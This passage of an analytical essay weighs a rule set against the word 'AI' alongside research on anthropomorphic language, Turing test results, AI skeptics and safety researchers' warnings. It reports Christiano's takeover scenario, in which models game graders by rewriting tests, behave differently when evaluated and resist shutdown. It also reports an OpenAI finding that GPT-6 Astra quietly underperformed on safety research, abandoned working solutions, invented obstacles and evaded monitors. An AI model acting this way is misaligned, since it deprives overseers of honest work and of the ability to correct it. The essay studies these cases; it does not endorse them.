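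A newer study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), also found almost no effect. It asked Americans for their views before and after they read a packet of seven or eight pages of ordinary journalism and company explainers. Half of the main packets were about language models and half about recommendation systems, and each came in a humanlike and a plain version. For example, the humanlike version said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". After exclusions, 815 people remained, including 97 who instead read articles about the dangers of AI.

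Hou and colleagues used a statistical method that can support the conclusion that there is no effect. The evidence favored no difference between the two wordings on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other, which asked whether AI will be as good as human teachers. The articles about danger, however, made readers less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make it safe. A text's content seems to matter more than whether its verbs suit a machine.

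One null result bears directly on Tucker's claim that wording hides who is responsible. The plain packet on recommendation systems replaced "smart engines which make predictions" with algorithms "that companies use to make predictions", almost exactly as her fourth rule requires. Yet its readers were no more inclined to blame developers when a system caused harm. The test made the effect Tucker describes hard to detect, because the question listed the user, the developer and the AI system and asked people to rank them. Newspaper readers get no such list and might not think of the developer at all. Hou and colleagues also point out that small effects could build up over years of reading. And the plain version kept the phrase "today's AI boom", so they tested the rule about agency but not the ban on the word "AI".

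*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 470 participants. Three groups watched videos of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and a fourth group saw no video. Those who saw the companion video believed more strongly that the models have mental capacities such as intentions and memory. The result held up nine months later with 604 people. In that round, the video presenting models as machines also made people less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves.

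The videos differed in what they explained as well as in their vocabulary, so this fits Hou and colleagues' finding that content matters more. It also supports Tucker's first rule, since the machine video explained how the technology works, as she asks writers to do. FrameWorks, too, corrected some misconceptions by explaining more while still saying "AI". The case for giving up the word therefore rests mainly on Tucker's other hope, that it will make writers explain more, which these experiments did not test because they studied readers.

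### Objections to the marketing argument

A name can begin as advertising and still refer to something real. According to the Icelandic sagas, Erik the Red chose the name Greenland to attract settlers, but it still refers to a real place. Some of the harshest critics of AI marketing accept this point. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) agree that McCarthy chose the term "artificial intelligence" strategically, and say that AI as companies advertise it does not exist. But they deny that the phrase is like "the present King of France," which refers to nothing. They think the problem is the gap between what "intelligence" ordinarily means and what the systems do.

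LaCroix and colleagues use "glosslighting" to mean using a familiar word in a narrow technical sense, benefiting from the impression it makes, and retreating to the technical sense when someone objects. Their best example is "reasoning". The researchers who popularized "chain-of-thought" prompting, a way of getting a model to write out intermediate steps, left it open whether the model was "actually 'reasoning'". Yet they claimed in their paper's title that the method elicits reasoning. LaCroix and colleagues don't think the deception has to be intentional, as long as the effect is foreseeable and the field rewards it, which makes their charge easier to defend than Suchman's charge of "strategic vagueness". Their charge may also be broader than the center would like, because they count "language model" among the misleading terms.

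A harder objection for Bender is that some of these systems are no longer built for one purpose. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that people were once paid to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced the test, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent. It still falls short on most projects, but a single model is doing this varied work, so its breadth is not an illusion created by a shared name.

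Bender can answer that most of her list is unaffected. The programs that match faces and those that predict protein shapes are still separate systems, with their own training data and their own kinds of error. An agent may be able to run a face matcher, as a person can, but that doesn't make the matches more accurate. So Claude's score on freelance projects is no reason for a state to trust Rekognition with an applicant's benefits.

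She would have to give up the claim that every system under the label is purpose-built, but her point about borrowed credibility gets stronger as the models improve. Her list of products sold as AI includes software that supposedly tells from a photograph whether someone is a criminal. A company selling it can now point to Claude to make it seem credible, whereas in 1966 it could have pointed only to ELIZA.

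## The contrast with AI safety researchers

Tucker and AI safety researchers both fear that people will lose control over their own lives, but they disagree about the cause. Tucker blames companies that want profit and governments that want control, and denies that the threat comes from what computers can do. Safety researchers think that a sufficiently capable machine is dangerous in itself. They can accept nearly everything she says about corporate power, because greed gives companies a reason to build such machines quickly and carelessly. If a well-meaning company built a very capable system under honest public oversight, nothing in Tucker's essay suggests that people should fear it, but safety researchers would still consider it dangerous.

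Tucker wrote that computers were not "yet" capable of anything like human intelligence. Her denial therefore covered only the machines of 2022, and she did not say what she would think if more capable ones arrived. If any safety researcher has answered the center by name, the reply is not widely known, so readers have to infer the disagreement from what each side has told other audiences.

### Why safety researchers fear capable machines

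Paul Christiano gave an unusually stark statement of the safety position in November 2026, in three lectures in Toronto hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks. Christiano used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he began by saying there is a high risk of an "AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue goals and run things on Earth as humans do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

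His reasoning starts from how companies train models. According to Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*, Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. During training, a model attempts a task, a person or a program grades the result, and the developers' software adjusts the model to make whatever earned a high grade more likely. This procedure can't distinguish a good answer from one that only looks good to the grader. Suppose the task is to repair a faulty program, and the grader checks only whether the program passes a set of tests. A model that rewrites the tests gets the same score as one that repairs the fault, so training reinforces either behavior.

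Testing models before release may not catch such habits. In another lecture, which Gibbs (2026) covered in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano said that models can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behavior to what they think the evaluator is looking for. Good results may therefore show only that a model behaves well during tests. A more capable model should also be better at telling a test from real use, which is one reason safety researchers treat capability as a source of danger.

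This argument depends only on a system that is very good at getting high scores and people who give it real power. It would be just as strong if computers do not think, as Tucker maintains, and if the company that built the system meant well. The argument gives much less support to the three-year figure. Gamed grading explains how developers might end up with a system they did not want, but to take over, such systems would also need the access and skill to resist anyone who tried to switch them off. Christiano's date is a personal judgment, though he knows the field well.

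He also described how a system might resist by recruiting human allies and playing people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, he said, an ordinary person could not tell whether AI had caused the problem or a government or technology company was abusing AI. The public would urgently need to know which it was. Tucker's fourth rule, never to attribute agency to a technology, makes it hard to say that AI had caused the problem.

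### Whether a computer can pass for a person

In March 2022 Tucker saw no sign that a computer would soon pass for a person. Three years later, Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, reported that one had in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They ran Turing's game with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. They published a fuller version of the paper, with a longer test, as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026).

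Interrogators exchanged text messages with the person and the program at the same time, for up to five minutes. The programs were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and a version of ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa each played with two different prompts. One contained little more than background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that the program was human. The other also told the program to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked the program as the human.

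| Program | Online participants | Undergraduates | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 76 | 69 | 73 |
| LLaMa with persona | 65 | 45 | 56 |
| LLaMa without persona | 47 | 26 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 42 | 28 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 27 | 18 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 25 | 17 | 21 |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human more often than they picked the actual human, and so more than the half expected from random guessing. Turing's lower bar was that interrogators guess correctly at most 70 percent of the time. GPT-4.5 met it even without the persona, since interrogators were right in 64 percent of those games, although the undergraduates among them were right slightly more than 70 percent of the time.

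In a later round, 205 people played longer games of fifteen minutes. They still took GPT-5 for the human 59 percent of the time and LLaMa 56 percent, but ELIZA only 17 percent, according to *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026).

Tucker's claim is therefore out of date. It was understandable when she made it, because interrogators in earlier three-party tests had spotted older language models more than 90 percent of the time. But she was wrong to add that nobody was close, since a model passed the test three years later.

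Passing the Turing test shows that a program can imitate a person in a short text conversation with a stranger, not that it thinks or is conscious. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of the games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. They most often cited their partner's writing style to explain their verdicts. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or told their partners to ignore all previous instructions. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", and that the winning traits were not the mathematical and logical skills he thinks Turing had in mind.

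Tucker could also point out that much of the models' success came from people's work. Jones and Bergen chose the persona after trying five prompts on seven models, and without it GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA. Safety researchers will notice that Cameron Jones called the test "a game about lying" and thought the models were very good at it. Christiano's scenario requires systems that can deceive people. But the researchers had told these models to deceive, so the experiment is evidence that they can lie, not evidence about whether they would without instructions.

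The results support one part of Tucker's argument. She complained that people treat computers as authorities even though computers cannot "show up to human beings as friends". People will probably take a program for an authority more readily if it can chat like a friend, so she has more reason to worry now than in 2022.

### Whether warnings of catastrophe are advertising

Luccioni and LaCroix have a different explanation for talk of catastrophe. They argue that "AI" has no single referent because people use it for a method, a product, a field of research or a future system that nobody has built, and switch between these without saying so. In their best example, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, predicted that the world would use a lot more fossil fuel in four or five years, but advised anyone who wants a sustainable future to "lean into AI". Luccioni and LaCroix reply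 that the programs most useful for climate modeling and materials science are mostly small predictive ones, while large language models are driving the construction of data centers. Huang's argument looks much weaker once someone names the two technologies, which is good evidence for the center's rule to be specific.

They then argue that warnings make the companies look powerful. The sociologist Stanley Cohen used "moral panic" for an outbreak of public fear, usually of a marginalized group, that far exceeds the harm the group does. Luccioni and LaCroix think the panic about AI is unusual because the people who run the companies are spreading it. An executive who says a product could destroy civilization also tells investors that it is enormously powerful. The fear draws attention away from water use, labor exploitation and surveillance. It can also lead to licensing rules that large companies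 can afford to follow but smaller competitors can't.

Some warnings probably do work this way. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, described the people warning about AI as deeply divided factions, some motivated by revenue and others by distant dangers or present harms. But Luccioni and LaCroix say that the warnings come mainly from company leaders and investors, which is hard to reconcile with their own introduction. There they cite warnings from some of the field's most revered researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

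On October 8, 2026, Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which urges safety-minded employees to leave the companies that build the most advanced models. That appeal is hard to read as advertising for those companies. Researchers outside the companies have interests too, since alarm can bring them grants and attention, but they do not need investors to believe in OpenAI. Christiano is a harder case because he has just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, so a reader who judged warnings only by who gains from them would have to discount his.

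Dismissing a claim because of the speaker's motive would be a mistake, because motive does not settle whether the claim is true. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. Judging by motive would also lead to odd conclusions about people who offer reassurance. The interview that Luccioni and LaCroix quote on fossil fuels ran under a headline saying that Huang thinks "A.I. alarmism has gone too far". Huang has an interest in calming people down because he sells the chips that everyone in the industry needs, but that does not prove people should be frightened.

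A motive is a good reason to ask for independent evidence, so Luccioni and LaCroix are right to want it from companies. But their own argument lacks it too. Calling the fear of catastrophe a moral panic assumes that the fear is out of proportion, which safety researchers deny. Their list of alarming headlines also includes Anthropic's warning of "existential risks to humanity" in the filing for its stock market listing. That filing is weak evidence of hype, because companies disclose risks in such documents partly so that investors can't sue them later for staying silent.

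The technology critic Max Read makes a narrower and better version of the charge. In a 2025 interview with the Columbia Journalism Review, *Max Read on What 'AGI Is Coming' Actually Means*, he asks journalists to stop writing that AGI is coming. He says the term has no agreed definition and that such predictions help companies raise money. OpenAI had a contract that allowed it to cut ties with Microsoft once OpenAI's board declared that it had achieved AGI. But Read adds that a writer can give up "AGI" without saying that AI doesn't work or isn't powerful. Tucker, by contrast, rejected the word "AI" and played down what the machines can do in the same essay.

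### Critics of AI skepticism

Other writers think the skeptics are the ones misleading the public. According to CJR, the technology journalist Casey Newton argued that skeptics downplay AI's capabilities at their own risk. CJR put a similar argument to Read, who answered that journalists have not been underestimating AI, since the most prominent technology columnists at the biggest newspapers are plainly not skeptics. That is a fair reply about the press, but it doesn't settle whether the skeptics are right about AI's capabilities.

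Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, identifies three kinds of denial: that AI is incompetent, that it is only a "stochastic parrot", and that it will have little effect on the economy. He does not mention the center, and Tucker fits none of his categories neatly, because she fears surveillance software partly for what it lets governments do. But his answer to the parrot argument also applies to her claim that computers have nothing like human intelligence. If a chatbot can do almost instantly a job that took skilled people weeks, he argues, it will transform the world however it does the job. He adds that human thought may itself depend on matching patterns, as when a chess champion senses that a move is right without calculating.

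The essayist Freddie deBoer answers him point by point in *The Rage of the AI Guy*. DeBoer objects that a list of things language models can do does not refute a theory of how they work. He says that the models do not reason, that most of their achievements are "tricks", and that their unpredictable errors make them too risky for important jobs. He also distrusts anyone who claims to live at the turning point of history. He recalls that experts once expected the Human Genome Project to change human life forever, and that the results were underwhelming.

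DeBoer is right that performance alone cannot show how a model works. But he says the models' abilities don't matter to the parrot argument, then supports that argument by noting that ChatGPT could not beat a 1978 video game console at chess. If failures count as evidence, successes should too. His remark about tricks holds up poorly now that AI agents do so much better on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. His warning about prophecy holds up better, and it applies to Christiano's three years as much as to Mounk's new era.

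Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* complains that the left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI and has ceded the debate to the right. It quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who predicts that the left will come to regard this as a "generational mistake". The center remains politically active and has done more than most groups to expose particular surveillance systems. But an organization that avoids both the word "AI" and the subject of advanced capabilities will find it hard to influence the rules for those capabilities.

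### An OpenAI finding rewritten by the four rules

A recent finding shows how the center's rules handle the kind of behavior that worries safety researchers. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. A newspaper might summarize this as "AI sabotages safety research". A writer who followed Tucker's rules might produce something like this instead:

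OpenAI tested its large language model GPT-6 Astra on matched coding tasks. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as safety research, and about 16 percent when OpenAI framed it as research on making models more capable. OpenAI has not found the exact cause of the difference.

Three of the rules are easy to apply and improve the sentence. With specific wording, readers learn that the gap is six percentage points and that the model did poorly on both sets of tasks. Naming the company takes two more syllables than "AI". Tucker was thinking of trade secrets when she asked writers to state what is hidden, but the rule works just as well when the developer itself does not know the cause.

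The fourth rule is harder to follow. The rewritten version obeys it only by leaving out what the staff saw. OpenAI's employees did not abandon the working solutions, and writing "OpenAI trained the model to abandon working solutions" would suggest a decision the company did not make. OpenAI found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards high scores, but could not say exactly why. It also said that for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, an open refusal would arguably have been right. The problem was that the model kept quiet, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The difference between refusing openly and quietly doing worse is very hard to explain without describing something the model did.

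The center does not appear to have addressed this case in its published work, but Tucker's essay suggests it would answer that people trained and released the model and are responsible for what it does, just as a carmaker is responsible for brakes that fail even before its engineers find the fault. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap, so a change OpenAI made between the two models presumably caused the gap in the later one. This is a convincing account of who is responsible, but it is less help to someone deciding whether to trust the model with a task. That person needs to know what the model does and when, and "abandons working solutions" is the shortest accurate description.

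Luccioni and LaCroix give a reason the center might keep the rule anyway. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were behind a hacking incident at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Luccioni and LaCroix object that talk of "rogue" agents presented OpenAI's security failures as unpredictable quirks of the software. That is a real danger, but a writer can avoid it by reporting both what OpenAI failed to prevent and what its agents then did.

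The rule also gives writers a reason to ask questions. OpenAI associated the drop in GPT-6 Astra's work with the model's ethical doubts. A writer who could not attribute doubts to a machine would have to find out what the researchers had observed, presumably text that raised moral objections. Readers could then decide whether "doubts" was the right word.

### Rejecting the word and accepting the danger

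Jaron Lanier, the computer scientist who wanted less "AI storytelling", agrees with the center about the term "AI" and with safety researchers about the stakes. In the New Yorker's *There Is No A.I.* (2023), he rejects the term and asks people to stop mythologizing the technology. He regards the systems as a form of collaboration among the people whose words and pictures went into them. Boran (2026), in *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*, thinks Lanier's ideas have become more prescient with age. Yet Lanier allows that people could design and run the technology badly enough to cause human extinction. He thinks mythologizing it makes this more likely, because people will be worse at operating the technology if they imagine it is a creature.

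Lanier's employer complicates any argument based on motive. According to UnHerd, he has worked since 2006 at Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest investors. UnHerd's interviewer asked him whether the essay's title meant that he saw no problem in recent developments, which it did not.

Lanier thinks the danger lies in how people use their tools, which is close to Tucker's view of agency, while Christiano fears systems that pursue goals against everyone's wishes. But Lanier thinks extinction is possible even though he doesn't believe in "AI" at all, so a reader could accept the center's entire case against the term and still not know how dangerous the technology is. Conversely, Huang is happy to say "AI" but thinks people are too alarmed about it.
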